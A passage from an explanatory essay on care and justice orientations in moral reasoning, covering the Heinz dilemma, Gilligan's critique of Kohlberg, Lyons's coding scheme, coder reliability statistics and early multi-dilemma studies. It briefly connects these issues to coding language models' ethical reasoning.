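# The stability of care and justice orientations in moral reasoning across dilemma framings

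## Care, justice and three ways a dilemma can change

Moral orientation is a term from developmental psychology for the kind of consideration, care or justice, that a person mainly uses to describe and resolve a moral problem. Someone with a care orientation reasons from relationships, needs and the prevention of hurt to particular people, while someone with a justice orientation reasons from rights, duties, rules and fairness between persons. The American psychologist Carol Gilligan drew the distinction in the late 1970s, in a dispute with her colleague Lawrence Kohlberg over how to measure moral development. Psychologists have disagreed ever since about how much an orientation depends on the person and how much on the problem the interviewer chose. Researchers now face a similar question when they sort language models' written reasons by ethical outlook, because the result may reflect something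 lasting about a model or only how they phrased the question.

### The Heinz dilemma and Kohlberg's stages

Much of this research goes back to one short story. A woman is dying, and doctors think a single drug, a form of radium, might save her. The druggist in her town who discovered it pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. The woman's husband, Heinz, borrows from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later. The druggist refuses because he discovered the drug and means to make money from it. Heinz then breaks into the laboratory and steals the drug. Should he have done that, and why or why not?

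Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, paying little attention to whether they said yes or no, and sorted those reasons into six stages on three levels. On the preconventional level, people judge by their own needs: they want to avoid punishment (Stage 1) or gain something from an exchange (Stage 2). On the conventional level, they judge as members of a group. Stage 3 reasoning emphasizes being good in one's role, caring about other people's feelings and maintaining loyalty and trust, while Stage 4 reasoning emphasizes the duty to uphold the social order for everyone's welfare. On the postconventional level, people appeal to the social contract (Stage 5) or to universal ethical principles (Stage 6). Kohlberg held that people move through these stages in a fixed order and that each stage is more adequate than the one before it.

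Kohlberg also held that people reason at the same stage across dilemmas, or at two neighbouring stages while they are moving up. Wark (1996), in *Real-Life Moral Judgment*, cites the main evidence for this: 91% of Kohlberg's participants stayed at the same or an adjacent stage across all nine dilemmas of his test. She warns that the test and its scoring may exaggerate the consistency. The standard is also generous, because a person who wavers between Stage 3 and Stage 4 from one dilemma to the next counts as consistent, and Gilligan's objection starts with the distinction between those two stages.

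### Gilligan's objection

People have long praised women for their concern for others' feelings. Kohlberg's scale places this concern at Stage 3, one stage below reasoning about law and duty. In *In a Different Voice*, an essay first published in 1977, Gilligan (1985) called this a paradox: the traits that made women "good" also marked them as morally immature. Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with only boys and men. When he, Gilligan and two colleagues scored high-school students in 1971, the girls were mostly at Stage 3 and the boys more often at Stage 4, a difference Gilligan came to attribute to a fault in the scale.

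Her own evidence came from 29 women who were deciding whether to continue a pregnancy. She interviewed them about the decision and then gave them three of Kohlberg's dilemmas. In their answers she found that care reasoning develops from concern with one's own survival, to seeing goodness as looking after others at one's own expense, to a principle of nonviolence that protects oneself as well as others. Kohlberg regarded the way several of the women talked about morality in general as postconventional, but he judged none of them to be principled in their answers to his hypothetical dilemmas.

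The objection conflates two claims. The first is that Kohlberg's test gives women lower scores than men. Wark (1992), in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-Role, and Type of Moral Dilemma*, reports that a 1984 review by the psychologist Lawrence Walker found no sex difference in most studies. Where men did score higher, Walker attributed the gap to early versions of the scoring manual and to differences in education and social class. Not everyone accepted his review, but later studies supported it. The second claim is that the scale ranks care reasoning too low, which Walker's review can't settle. If men and women use care reasoning about equally often, their average scores will match even on a scale that undervalues it. So care and justice can still be distinct kinds of reasoning without the sex difference that made the distinction famous.

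### One verdict, two kinds of reason

People can conclude that Heinz should steal the drug by reasoning from either care or justice. One of the women in Gilligan's study asked "who is going to be hurt more", and weighed the druggist's lost income against the patient's death. This is a care answer because she compares what will happen to two particular people. Someone reasoning from justice would argue that the right to life comes before the right to property, whoever the druggist is and whoever needs the drug. A coder who recorded only "steal" would miss this difference in reasoning.

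Either orientation can also lead to the opposite verdict. Someone reasoning from care might conclude that Heinz shouldn't steal, for fear that he will go to prison and leave his wife to face her illness alone. A justice argument against the theft might be that nobody's property is safe if each customer may decide when a price is unfair. We can therefore infer little about a person's orientation from their choice, because orientation concerns the reasons behind it.

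Researchers therefore count the reasons in a response, calling each codable reason a consideration. In 1983, the psychologist Nona Lyons published the main scheme for sorting considerations into care and justice. The care share is the percentage of considerations that coders mark as care, and the orientation with more considerations predominates. If a respondent gives three care reasons and one justice reason, the care share is 75 percent and care predominates.

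Two categories may be too few. In their essay "Justice, Care, and Gender", the philosophers Flanagan and Jackson point to people whose morality centres on personal integrity or on liberation, and they find it hard to place courage or moderation in either category. One of Gilligan's own respondents, a sixteen-year-old, defended the theft because self-preservation "comes before anything in life", which is neither care nor justice in any ordinary sense. A care share describes only the part of an answer that fits the two categories.

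### What Gilligan claimed about stability

Gilligan claimed that most people use both orientations but that one of them prevails. Flanagan and Jackson give the figures that she and her colleagues relied on. Most people bring up both kinds of consideration when they discuss moral problems, but over two-thirds put three-quarters or more of their considerations in one mode, which means a care share of at least 75 or at most 25.

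Gilligan's account of childhood explains why she would expect a person's moral orientation to last. Every small child is weaker than its parents and also attached to them. Experiencing weakness prepares the child for ideas of fairness, and experiencing attachment prepares it for compassion, so everyone acquires the makings of both orientations. Growing up as a boy or a girl then gives more weight to one. Wark concludes that Gilligan, like Kohlberg, assumed that a person's moral judgment stays consistent across types of dilemma.

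The two-thirds figure measures how lopsided people's answers are about one problem, so it doesn't establish which way the same person will lean on the next. In a 1988 study by Gilligan and Jane Attanucci, for example, each participant discussed a different dilemma from his or her own life. A woman who gave mostly care reasons may have had a care orientation, or she may have chosen a problem that prompted care reasons, such as one with her sister. In her 1977 essay, Gilligan had already complained that Kohlberg failed to separate the effects of age, sex, type of decision and type of dilemma, and she conceded that her own comparison didn't separate the effects of occasion and sex.

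In the 1980s, Gilligan added a comparison between moral perspectives and ambiguous pictures. The abstract of her later chapter *Moral orientation and moral development*, as given in the Diversity Reading List, begins with two examples, a drawing that can be seen as a young woman or an old one and an outline that can be seen as a vase or two faces. Viewers see one image first and, even after seeing both, often find one more compelling. Santa Clara University explains that Gilligan used the comparison to show how two moral perspectives can exist side by side, one based on the injunction not to treat others unfairly and the other on the injunction not to turn away from someone in need.

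Taken literally, the image and the claim about a prevailing orientation predict different data. Suppose an interviewer gives the same person five dilemmas. If one orientation prevails in that person, the care share should fall on the same side of 50 in all or nearly all of them. If moral problems work like the vase and the faces, each answer should still be lopsided, because the viewer sees one figure at a time, but the side may change between dilemmas, or even within one dilemma when the interviewer asks whether there is another way to look at it. Both accounts predict lopsided answers, so one answer per person isn't enough to distinguish them.

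Flanagan and Jackson mention a study from Gilligan's group in which teenagers easily switched orientation when the interviewer asked for another way to think about the problem, yet all of them thought their preferred mode led to the most defensible solution. This suggests that people have a default orientation but can switch when asked. It is therefore important to distinguish spontaneous answers from prompted ones, since only spontaneous answers can show a default.

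Flanagan and Jackson also think the image misleads in two respects. First, many moral problems are less open to a second reading than those drawings are. Second, and more important in their view, nobody can see the duck and the rabbit in the well-known drawing at once, whereas moral deliberation takes time, and a person can weigh both kinds of reason together. For example, someone could argue that Heinz should steal the drug both because it is his wife who is dying and because any human life matters more than a greedy pharmacist's extra profit. If Flanagan and Jackson are right, care shares near 50 should be common. The two-thirds figure counts somewhat against that, although a lopsided answer may only mean that the speaker stopped talking once she had a good enough reason.

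### Content, relationship and wording

Whether an orientation is stable when the dilemma changes depends on what changes.

In a content change, the respondent gets a different moral conflict. For example, a neighbour who saw Heinz climb out of the laboratory window after the theft has to decide whether to report him. In a relationship change, the conflict stays the same, but the closeness of the people or the size of the stakes differs. The dying woman might be a stranger to Heinz, or the drug might ease her pain without saving her life. In a wording change, the facts stay the same, and only the phrasing, order, language or answer format differs. The interviewer might begin with the druggist, his discovery and his costs, and mention the dying wife last, or might replace the open question with two printed answers to tick. Writers often use "framing" for all three kinds of change, but in the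 strict sense it covers only a wording change.

A person who moves from care to justice when the conflict changes may simply be noticing morally relevant differences, and a person who never shifts might be missing them. Flanagan and Jackson ask their readers to imagine somebody who treats the repayment of foreign loans as a question of love between nations, or a mother who regards every kindness to her children as a debt. Both ways of thinking are possible but odd. An explicit contract between strangers is a good reason to think about fairness. The data they cite suggest that most people respond to such features. Both sexes give the most justice reasons in response to the Heinz dilemma and Kohlberg's other standard dilemmas, and more care reasons in response to stories that highlight attachment.

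Changes in relationship are harder to judge. A husband has commitments to his wife that he doesn't have to a stranger, so it seems reasonable for care to weigh more when the patient is his wife. A strict impartialist would reply that both lives are worth the same. Gilligan's interviews include a case of this kind. A 31-year-old woman believed it would be right to steal a drug to save another person, but she would find it difficult to steal one to save herself. She explained this in terms of rules and social consensus, saying that someone who acts only for herself has no consensus behind her. Gilligan interpreted this as a woman's uncertainty about her right to make moral claims. It could also reflect the ordinary moral view that breaking a rule is easier to justify when somebody else benefits.

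This kind of defence doesn't apply to a wording change. Any reason Heinz has to break in stays the same when the narrator tells the story in a different order. A respondent who appeals to the wife's suffering in one version and to the druggist's rights in the other hasn't learned anything new in between. A milder reading is that she holds both reasons and mentions whichever one the phrasing brought to mind. Even so, each answer would include only some of her reasons, and a coder who took it for her orientation would be wrong.

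Gilligan noticed that women tended to ask for missing facts about the people in a hypothetical dilemma, or to supply them. One woman inferred from Heinz's failure to find $2,000 that he had little money, and then reasoned about what prison would do to such a man. Changing a dilemma's order or wording can change how readers fill such gaps. If an opening about the druggist's discovery makes a reader picture a struggling inventor, she is in effect responding to a different story, and what looks like a wording effect is partly a change in content.

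### The same score or the same rank

"Stable" also has two meanings. A person may get the same score in every dilemma, or people may keep their rank relative to one another even though everyone's score changes. The invented care shares below show how much these two kinds of stability can differ.

| Respondent | Heinz dilemma | Another dilemma: everyone's score rises | Another dilemma: the order reverses |
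|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 70 | 40 |

When everyone's score rises by 30 points, B goes from mostly justice to mostly care. But C is still the most care-minded of the three and A the least, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is perfect. When the order reverses, A and C trade places but the group average stays at 40, so a researcher who looked only at averages would see no change.

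Gilligan's claim that one orientation prevails requires a person's score to stay about the same across dilemmas, or at least on the same side of 50. A more modest idea of orientation requires only that people keep the same rank relative to one another. For example, talkative people say less at a funeral than at a party, but they say more than quiet people at both. A shift in scores between dilemmas therefore doesn't by itself rule out orientations in this more modest sense.

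When a dilemma's content changes, it is fairer to test only whether respondents keep their rank order, since a new conflict may give everyone good reason to move. A change in wording calls for the stricter test of whether each person's care share stays the same. Suppose telling the story in another order raised every respondent's care share by 30 points. The ranking would not change and the correlation would still be perfect, but each person would have given different reasons about the same facts.

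## Lyons's coding scheme: how an interview becomes a care or justice score

Every care share depends on which parts of an answer a coder counts as considerations and which orientation the coder assigns to each. Nona Lyons wrote rules for both decisions while working with Gilligan at Harvard. Their research group set out the rules in a 1982 report, and Lyons presented them to other researchers in *Two Perspectives* (1983).

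Lyons developed her categories from interviews with children, adolescents and adults. She also wrote a companion scheme for how people describe themselves, which helps explain some of her rules about moral reasons. She associated justice with a "separate" self, which deals with others as independent individuals through fairness, rules and the duties of a role. She associated care with a "connected" self, which depends on others and responds to their needs.

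### From the interview to a list of reasons

The interviewer asks the respondent to recall a moral conflict in which he or she wasn't sure what was right. The interviewer then asks what the conflict was, what the respondent did, whether it was the right thing to do, and how the respondent knew.

The coder first marks every consideration in the transcript, leaving out background facts and the decision itself. It is often unclear where one consideration ends and the next begins. "She was ill and she was frightened" could be one consideration about a woman's welfare or two. A coder who counts two gives care more weight in the final score than a coder who counts one, even if both define care the same way.

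Next, the coder records whether each consideration belongs to the construction, resolution or evaluation of the problem. The construction is the respondent's account of what made the problem a moral conflict. The resolution covers the reasons for the decision, and the evaluation covers the reasons for thinking afterwards that the decision was right or wrong. Keeping these parts separate lets a researcher see, for instance, that someone described the problem in terms of a friend's feelings but used a rule to resolve it, a pattern that is lost when the coder adds up the considerations from all three parts.

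Finally, the coder sorts each consideration into one of ten categories, five for care and five for justice.

| Care | Justice |
|---|---|
| Effects on other people, without further detail | Effects on oneself, without further detail |
| Keeping or repairing a relationship, or responding to someone on whom one depends | Obligations, duties and commitments |
| Another person's welfare, avoiding conflict, or relieving a burden or suffering | Rules, standards and principles, including treating others as one would want to be treated |
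| Putting the situation before the principle | Putting the principle before the situation |
| Care for oneself, or weighing it against care for others | Recognizing that other people have circumstances of their own |

The idea of the separate self helps explain why the last category, attention to someone else's circumstances, counts as justice even though it sounds caring. A respondent who says "that's her life, and she sees it her own way" recognizes a boundary between two people, and she may do nothing for the other woman.

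Coders use these categories for the construction and the resolution, and a shorter list for the evaluation. They code the evaluation as care if the respondent judges the decision by how things worked out or whether a relationship survived, and as justice if the respondent judges it by how it was reached or whether a principle was upheld.

### An answer coded in full

Suppose a warehouse worker gives this invented answer:

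"A man on my night shift kept nodding off, and I didn't know whether to report him. He had a new baby and was worn out. But under the safety rules you have to report it, and they apply to everyone. I could have got into trouble, too. I decided to talk to him first because I didn't want to destroy the trust between us. I took over his forklift hours so he could rest. I'd also promised his wife I would look out for him. I think it was right. He caught up on his sleep, and we're still friends."

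The opening sentence describes the choice, and "I think it was right" is a verdict, so the coder skips both. That leaves eight considerations.

| Reason | Part of the problem | Category | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was worn out | Construction | Another's welfare | Care |
| The safety rules apply to everyone | Construction | Rules | Justice |
| I could have got into trouble | Construction | Effects on oneself, no detail | Justice |
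| I didn't want to destroy the trust | Resolution | Keeping a relationship | Care |
| He needed to rest | Resolution | Relieving a burden | Care |
| I'd promised his wife | Resolution | Commitment | Justice |
| He caught up on his sleep | Evaluation | How things worked out | Care |
| We're still friends | Evaluation | Relationship kept | Care |

Five of the eight considerations are care, so the care share is 62.5 and care predominates.

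Two of the justice codes are open to dispute. Many readers would take the promise to the man's wife as concern for the family, and the fear of getting into trouble has little to do with either fairness or care. Moving one of these reasons to care would raise the care share to 75, and moving both would raise it to 87.5. Lyons had rules for both cases, and they affect what a care share means.

### Duty, self-interest and mixed reasons

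Lyons's scheme always codes duty as justice because, in its picture of the separate self, obligations come from the roles people hold and the agreements they make. This works well for a judge or a night watchman, but less well in families, where people often use the language of duty to talk about attachment. A man who says "she's my wife, I have to help her" may be thinking about her or about what husbands owe their wives, and the rule codes both meanings as justice.

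Rothbart, Hanley and Albert (1986), in *Gender Differences in Moral Reasoning*, followed Lyons's scheme closely. They coded "I had no other choice" as an obligation, and therefore as justice, wherever it occurred. They also expected the Heinz dilemma to bring out justice reasons, partly because marriage involves duty and commitment. So when Heinz appeals to his marriage, part of what makes the dying woman's case special to him can be counted as justice.

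This makes it harder to study how changes in relationship affect moral reasoning. Suppose a researcher replaces a stranger with a brother, and the respondent now gives two more reasons, one about affection and one about what brothers owe each other. The coder adds one care consideration and one justice consideration. If the first answer was evenly split, the care share stays at 50, although the respondent has reacted strongly to the closer relationship.

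When somebody mentions only what a decision would do to him, the coder marks the reason as justice. This rule also follows from the separate self. Lyons's definition of justice, as Wark reports it, includes conflicting claims between oneself and others, and the speaker is putting forward one side of such a conflict. If he explains that he too needs looking after, the coder marks the reason as care for oneself. The warehouse worker's "I could have got into trouble" is justice, but "I had to look after myself as well, I was close to breaking down" would be care. The code can therefore depend on how much a person elaborates, which depends partly on how hard the interviewer presses.

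Under this rule, the justice total includes reasons that nobody would call just. Gilligan's sixteen-year-old, who defended stealing the drug as self-preservation, would probably get a justice code for that reason. Responses to a dilemma in which the respondent risks punishment will also get justice codes for fear alone, whether or not the dilemma makes anyone think about fairness.

Lyons's coders also had to give each consideration a single code, so they couldn't mark the same reason as both care and justice. This keeps the arithmetic simple and fits the view that the two orientations are separate ways of seeing a problem. But people do give reasons that belong to both. For example, a student interviewed by Rothbart and colleagues said that "people are more important than tools", which states a principle about the worth of persons and also puts concern for people first.

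The ban on double coding makes answers look more one-sided. If an answer has two plain care reasons and two mixed ones, a coder who resolves both mixed reasons as care gives it a care share of 100 percent. If she may code the mixed reasons twice, she counts four care and two justice considerations, and the share falls to 67 percent. Rothbart and colleagues allowed double coding and found far fewer answers with only one orientation than Lyons had. They thought their coding might partly explain the difference.

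### Why the manual began with real-life dilemmas

The Harvard group built its manual on conflicts from people's own lives because answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not yield consistent categories. Those answers may be harder to sort because the dilemma already defines the problem. In the Heinz dilemma, Kohlberg has set the wife's life against the druggist's property, so a respondent who repeats these facts may be giving a reason or only retelling the story. In a personal story, the respondent decides what the problem is, so the construction of the problem consists of his or her own reasons.

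Rothbart and colleagues note that Lyons used three types of dilemma but reported results only for the open-ended question about the respondent's own life. Comparing the same people's answers across the three types would have been an early test of whether their orientation was stable. The results would have been hard to interpret, however, because coding categories that fit one type of answer better than another can make scores differ even if a person's orientation does not change.

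Wark views Lyons's system more favourably. She found it the most reliable of those available and considered it suitable for hypothetical dilemmas too. Her coders applied it to Kohlberg's dilemmas with little disagreement, so the difficulty can apparently be overcome. But agreement between coders wouldn't show that a "justice" code measures the same thing in a story about Heinz as in a story about one's own marriage. Two coders who both code every mention of the druggist's rights as justice will agree, whether the respondent cares about those rights or is only summarising the plot.

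### The first results

The 1982 report covers 36 people, of whom 30 gave a real-life dilemma that the coders could use. Care predominated in the answers of 12 of the 16 women and girls (75%), and justice predominated in the answers of 11 of the 14 men and boys (79%).

Rothbart and colleagues cite Lyons's finding that 37% of the female respondents gave no justice considerations and 36% of the male respondents gave no care considerations. In this sample, that is six women or girls and five men or boys. Much of the early support for the idea that some people see only one side of a moral problem comes from these eleven people, and the rule against double coding may have increased their number.

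Lyons's sample was small and unusual. Its members were aged from eight to sixty or more, and Lyons selected them for high levels of intelligence, education and social class. Rothbart and colleagues gave this as a reason for doing their own study. Each respondent also discussed a different dilemma, as in Gilligan and Attanucci's 1988 study, so the difference between the sexes may come from the dilemmas they chose. Wark sees this problem in both studies.

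### What 84% agreement is worth

Two pairs of coders independently marked considerations in the same transcripts, and they agreed on 75% and 76% of them. One pair agreed on 84% when sorting considerations into care and justice.

Disagreements at the two steps compound. If coders find the same consideration three times out of four and then give it the same code 84% of the time, they agree on both for about 63% of the considerations (0.75 × 0.84 = 0.63). This assumes that the 84% figure covers only considerations that both coders had found. A missed consideration matters most in a short answer. A respondent who gives two care considerations and one justice consideration is scored as mainly care, but if the coder overlooks one of the care considerations, the result is a tie.

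The sorting figure also includes agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 80 of 100 considerations as care and 20 as justice, and they agree on 84. Their codes would look like this:

| | Second coder: care | Second coder: justice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: care | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| First coder: justice | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose the coders hadn't read the transcripts and had assigned codes at random in the same proportions. They would both choose care for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the considerations and both choose justice for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

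Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the largest amount of agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

So these coders achieved half of the possible improvement over guessing. The problem is clearest in the justice row, where the second coder agreed with only 12 of the first coder's 20 justice codes. Anyone studying justice, the rarer orientation, would be working with codes that a second reader rejects 40% of the time.

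The correction depends on how lopsided the codes are. If both coders had split the considerations evenly, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68. Lyons's own kappa may be closer to 0.68, because many women in her sample mainly used care and many men mainly used justice, so the codes for the whole group could have been fairly balanced. An 80/20 split is more likely when every respondent discusses the same dilemma and that dilemma brings out mostly one kind of reason. The same is true when a model judge (a language model that codes another model's text) replaces a human coder.

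This is a particular problem for studies of stability. If each answer contains only five considerations, coding one of them differently is enough to change a person's care share from 60% to 40%, which could look like a change of orientation between two dilemmas. Before attributing such a difference to the dilemmas, a researcher would want to know how often two coders differ that much on the same answer.

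### Five classes and a score from 0 to 100

Predominance scoring allows only care, justice or a tie, so an answer with 51% care considerations gets the same score as one with only care considerations. In 1988 Gilligan and Jane Attanucci replaced it with five classes. Haviv and Leman list these in *Moral decision-making in real life* as care only, care focus, care justice, justice focus and justice only. Gilligan's group used the term "focus" when at least three-quarters of the considerations were of one kind.

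The two systems can disagree about whether someone has changed. Here are four possible answers with eight considerations each.

| Care and justice considerations | Care share | Lyons's predominance | Gilligan and Attanucci's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 100 | Care | Care only |
| 7 and 1 | 87.5 | Care | Care focus |
| 5 and 3 | 62.5 | Care | Care justice |
| 3 and 5 | 37.5 | Justice | Care justice |

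A respondent who gives the third answer to one dilemma and the fourth to another has switched orientation by Lyons's measure, but stays in the same class by Gilligan and Attanucci's. Someone who gives the first answer and then the third is consistent by Lyons's measure but moves two classes. Researchers studying the same people could therefore reach opposite conclusions about stability, depending on which system they used.

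The extra classes can show differences that predominance hides. *The Wonder of Interpersonal Relationships VIc* quotes Gilligan recalling that, among the medical students in the 1988 study, half of the men used only justice and the other half used both orientations, while a third of the women used only justice. A count of predominance wouldn't separate a man who never mentions care from one who mentions it often but gives slightly more justice reasons. Gilligan says the students were responding to Kohlberg's hypothetical dilemmas, whereas Wark says the participants reported dilemmas from their own lives. The discrepancy matters because the original coders had trouble with answers to hypothetical dilemmas.

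The psychologist Dennis Krebs and his colleagues gave the five classes numbers in 1994: 100 for care only, 75 for care focus, 50 for an equal mixture, 25 for justice focus and 0 for justice only. Wark, who used the same scale, explains that the coder scores each judgment the respondent makes, rather than the whole answer, and then averages the scores for that dilemma. The result is still a percentage of care, but a single judgment can now count as partly care and partly justice.

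This restores much of what Lyons excluded by banning double coding. In the warehouse answer, a coder could score the promise to the man's wife as an equal mixture of care and justice, at 50. The five care reasons get 100 each and the other two justice reasons get 0, so the average is 550 / 8, or about 69. Lyons's method gave the same answer 62.5.

A respondent can average near 50 in two ways. They might combine care and justice in every judgment, as Flanagan and Jackson think people often do, or they might make four judgments based only on care and four based only on justice. The first pattern suggests someone who weighs both kinds of reason together, while the second could come from someone who alternates between two views, as people do with the vase-and-faces picture. Distinguishing the two patterns requires the scores for individual judgments.

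The number of judgments also affects how precise the average is. In one of Wark's studies, participants made about seven scorable judgments per dilemma, while Haviv and Leman's participants made about twelve. If a coder changes one judgment from pure justice to pure care, the average rises by 14 points with seven judgments and by 8 with twelve.

Researchers who use this scale usually call a person consistent if his or her scores on different dilemmas fall in the same class or in two neighbouring ones. This test is lenient when there are only two dilemmas. If people landed in the five classes at random, with equal probability, 13 of the 25 pairs of classes would pass, or 52%. With four dilemmas, passing by chance is much harder, because only 61 of the 625 combinations stay within two neighbouring classes, or about 10%.

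Agreement figures for the 0 to 100 scale call for the same caution as Lyons's percentages. In Wark's second study, another scorer independently scored a quarter of the answers. The two scorers counted as agreeing if their averages differed by no more than 12.5 points, half the distance between neighbouring classes. For a dilemma about a prejudiced professor, they agreed on 100% of the answers, yet the correlation between their scores was only .22. Wark explains that the scores hardly varied. Nearly everyone gave justice reasons, so both scorers assigned similar low scores. The 100% agreement is therefore little evidence that they could tell a slightly more caring answer from a slightly less caring one.

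High correlations can overstate agreement between coders. Haviv and Leman report 86% agreement on impersonal dilemmas and 89% on antisocial ones, alongside correlations of .857 and .887. The percentages appear to be the correlations, rounded. But a correlation would be perfect even if one coder scored every answer 25 points higher than the other. If a different coder had scored each dilemma, that gap would look like a change in the respondent.

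### A questionnaire without coders

One way to avoid these disagreements is to remove the coder, as Gump, Baker and Roll did with the questionnaire in *The moral justification scale* (2000). Respondents read six short stories, of which two raise justice issues, two raise care issues and two mix them. The answers are in a fixed format, so two people who score the same form will get the same result. Expert judges mostly confirmed that the material represented the two orientations.

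The scale scores care and justice separately, which is an advantage over a care share, where any gain for care is a loss for justice. A respondent who finds both kinds of reason compelling can score high on both, and one who finds neither compelling can score low on both. Both respondents would have a care share near 50.

The questionnaire also measures something slightly different from an interview, because respondents react to reasons somebody else has written instead of having to think of their own. They may approve of a reason that would never have occurred to them, so the scores can't show which orientation they would have offered first.

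Gump, Baker and Roll report three kinds of reliability:

| | Care | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | .75 | .64 |
| Correlation between two halves of the scale | .72 | .60 |
| Correlation after about two weeks | .61 | .69 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how far people who score high on one item also score high on the others. It rises when the items correlate more strongly and when a test has more items. If each subscale consisted of six scores, one per vignette, an alpha of .75 would need an average correlation between vignettes of only .33, and an alpha of .64 would need about .23. With more items, even weaker correlations would be enough. The paper calls the values adequate, which is fair for a short questionnaire, but people could still have answered quite differently from one vignette to the next.

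The two-week figures come closest to what people usually mean by stability. Respondents filled in the scale twice, and those who scored higher than others the first time tended to do so again. The correlation was .61 for care and .69 for justice, so one set of scores accounts for about 37% of the variation in the other for care and about 48% for justice.

The retest sample also seems to have been very small. The paper reports both correlations as significant at the 5% level, although it uses the 1% level elsewhere. If it reports the strictest level each result reached, the retest involved only about a dozen people. With twelve respondents, a correlation of .61 is compatible with true values from about .06 to .88.

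A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't test other framings, because the respondents saw the same vignettes both times. Suppose one story begins with a frightened child, and this detail leads some readers to favour the care reasons. If they respond to it the same way two weeks later, their high care scores will look stable. If the story had begun with the rule that the child's father broke, those readers might have favoured justice both times, and the retest correlation would have been just as high. Repeating a questionnaire holds the conflict, the relationships and the wording constant, so any effect they have on the answers can look like part of a stable trait.

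In the retest, care scores correlated at only .61 even though the vignettes were identical, so a correlation of about .6 between an original and a reworded version wouldn't show that the new wording had changed people's rank order. A much lower correlation would, provided that both comparisons used enough people.

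## The first tests with several dilemmas, 1986 to 1988

To find out whether an orientation belongs to the person, a researcher has to give that person more than one conflict. Three groups published studies of this kind between 1986 and 1988. Rothbart, Hanley and Albert interviewed each student on three problems. Walker, de Vries and Trevethan compared Kohlberg's dilemmas with conflicts from people's own lives, and Donenberg and Hoffman gave abstract and interpersonal dilemmas to children and adolescents.

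### Fifty students and three questions

Rothbart and colleagues recruited 25 women and 25 men aged 18 to 25, all full-time students at the University of Oregon. Each interview took about half an hour, and the interviewer used prepared follow-up questions to get the students to elaborate. The students discussed the Heinz dilemma first, then how a person makes decisions about physical intimacy. Last, they described a moral dilemma from their own lives.

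The researchers chose the first two questions to elicit contrasting kinds of reasoning. They expected students to give justice reasons about Heinz because he faces a legal question, whether to break into a drugstore, and has few alternatives. They expected care reasons about intimacy because the question concerns a relationship and the answer depends heavily on the situation. The third question let the students choose the subject, and they talked about leaving home, lying for a friend, cheating in a relationship, pressure to take drugs, and religion.

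Coders who didn't know the students' sex sorted the statements by Lyons's categories. Two of them worked independently on five of the interviews and reached 83% agreement, a figure that covers both finding the statements and sorting them. The researchers then calculated what proportion of each student's statements about each dilemma expressed justice. These are the averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

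| | Heinz | Physical intimacy | Own dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | .65 (.22) | .35 (.17) | .41 (.17) |
| Men | .70 (.16) | .38 (.23) | .54 (.20) |
| Difference | .05 | .03 | .13 |

Both women and men gave mostly justice reasons about the Heinz dilemma and mostly care reasons about intimacy. The women's average score fell by .30 from the first question to the second, and the men's fell by .32, but the women's and men's averages never differed by more than .13 on the same question.

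### More than half the students changed sides

Rothbart and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups or dilemmas with the remaining variation. The resulting ratio, F, should be near 1 if there is no real difference. For the dilemmas, F was 51.73, and chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in 10,000 times. For gender, F was 2.81, and chance would produce a value that high about one time in ten. Psychologists usually want no more than one in twenty, so the researchers called the gender effect marginal. They found no significant interaction between gender and dilemma, so they had no good evidence that the gap between the sexes varied from one dilemma to another.

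As a rough estimate from the F values, the change of dilemma accounts for about 52% of the variation among a student's own three scores, leaving aside the interaction, and gender accounts for 5 to 6% of the variation among the students' overall averages.

This comparison favours a large dilemma effect, because the researchers picked two dilemmas that they expected to produce different answers. If they had paired Heinz with another story about breaking the law, the effect would probably have been much smaller. Their result shows that changing the conflict can greatly change how people reason, but not how much their reasoning varies across the moral problems they ordinarily meet.

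The counts also rule out a large group of students, hidden by the averages, whose orientation never changed. Justice predominated in 38 of the 50 students' answers about Heinz, and care predominated in 39 students' answers about intimacy. Since these counts add up to 77, at least 27 students, more than half the sample, must have given mainly justice reasons to the first question and mainly care reasons to the second within one half-hour interview.

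This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of Gilligan's claim, on which one orientation prevails in a person whatever the problem. The weaker version, on which people only keep their rank relative to one another, could still be true. Rothbart and colleagues don't report any correlations between the dilemmas, but we can estimate the average correlation from the figures they do give:

1. Squaring the six standard deviations and averaging them gives .0375, the typical variance among students of the same sex on one dilemma.
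2. The dilemma averages imply a mean square of about 1.235 for the dilemma effect. Dividing this by the F value of 51.73 gives .0239, the variance that remains after removing the effect of the dilemma and each student's general level.
3. In this kind of analysis, the remaining variance equals the typical variance minus the average covariance between dilemmas. The covariance is therefore .0375 − .0239 = .0136.
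4. The average correlation is about .0136 / .0375 = .36.

As a check, the same figures predict an F value of 2.84 for gender, very close to the reported 2.81.

So students who gave more justice reasons than others about one problem had some tendency to do so about the next. The correlation of .36 is modest, and with fifty students it is imprecise. But the students in Oregon were answering three very different questions, and even when people filled in Gump, Baker and Roll's questionnaire twice, with identical stories, their scores correlated at only .61 and .69.

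Students' habits of phrasing, as well as their moral outlook, might produce this correlation. The coders always marked "I had no other choice" as justice and references to following one's wants and feelings as care, so a student who habitually uses one of these expressions would get the same code whatever the subject. A researcher could find out how much this matters by removing the stock phrases and checking whether the correlation remains.

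### How predominance scoring produced two types

Rothbart and colleagues also scored the interviews by predominance, much as Lyons had. They decided whether care or justice predominated in a student's answer to each question, then combined the three results into one overall orientation. By this measure, 14 of 23 men (61%) were mainly justice-oriented, compared with 5 of 23 women (22%). They left out two men and two women who showed no overall predominance.

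These percentages alone might suggest that most men and most women reason differently. The difference is also statistically significant at the 1% level, although the test on the proportions showed only a marginal effect of gender in the same interviews.

We can see why if we treat the averages as if they came from two imaginary students and score those students the same way. Each student's overall orientation is the one that predominates in two of the three answers.

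| | Heinz | Physical intimacy | Own dilemma | Overall |
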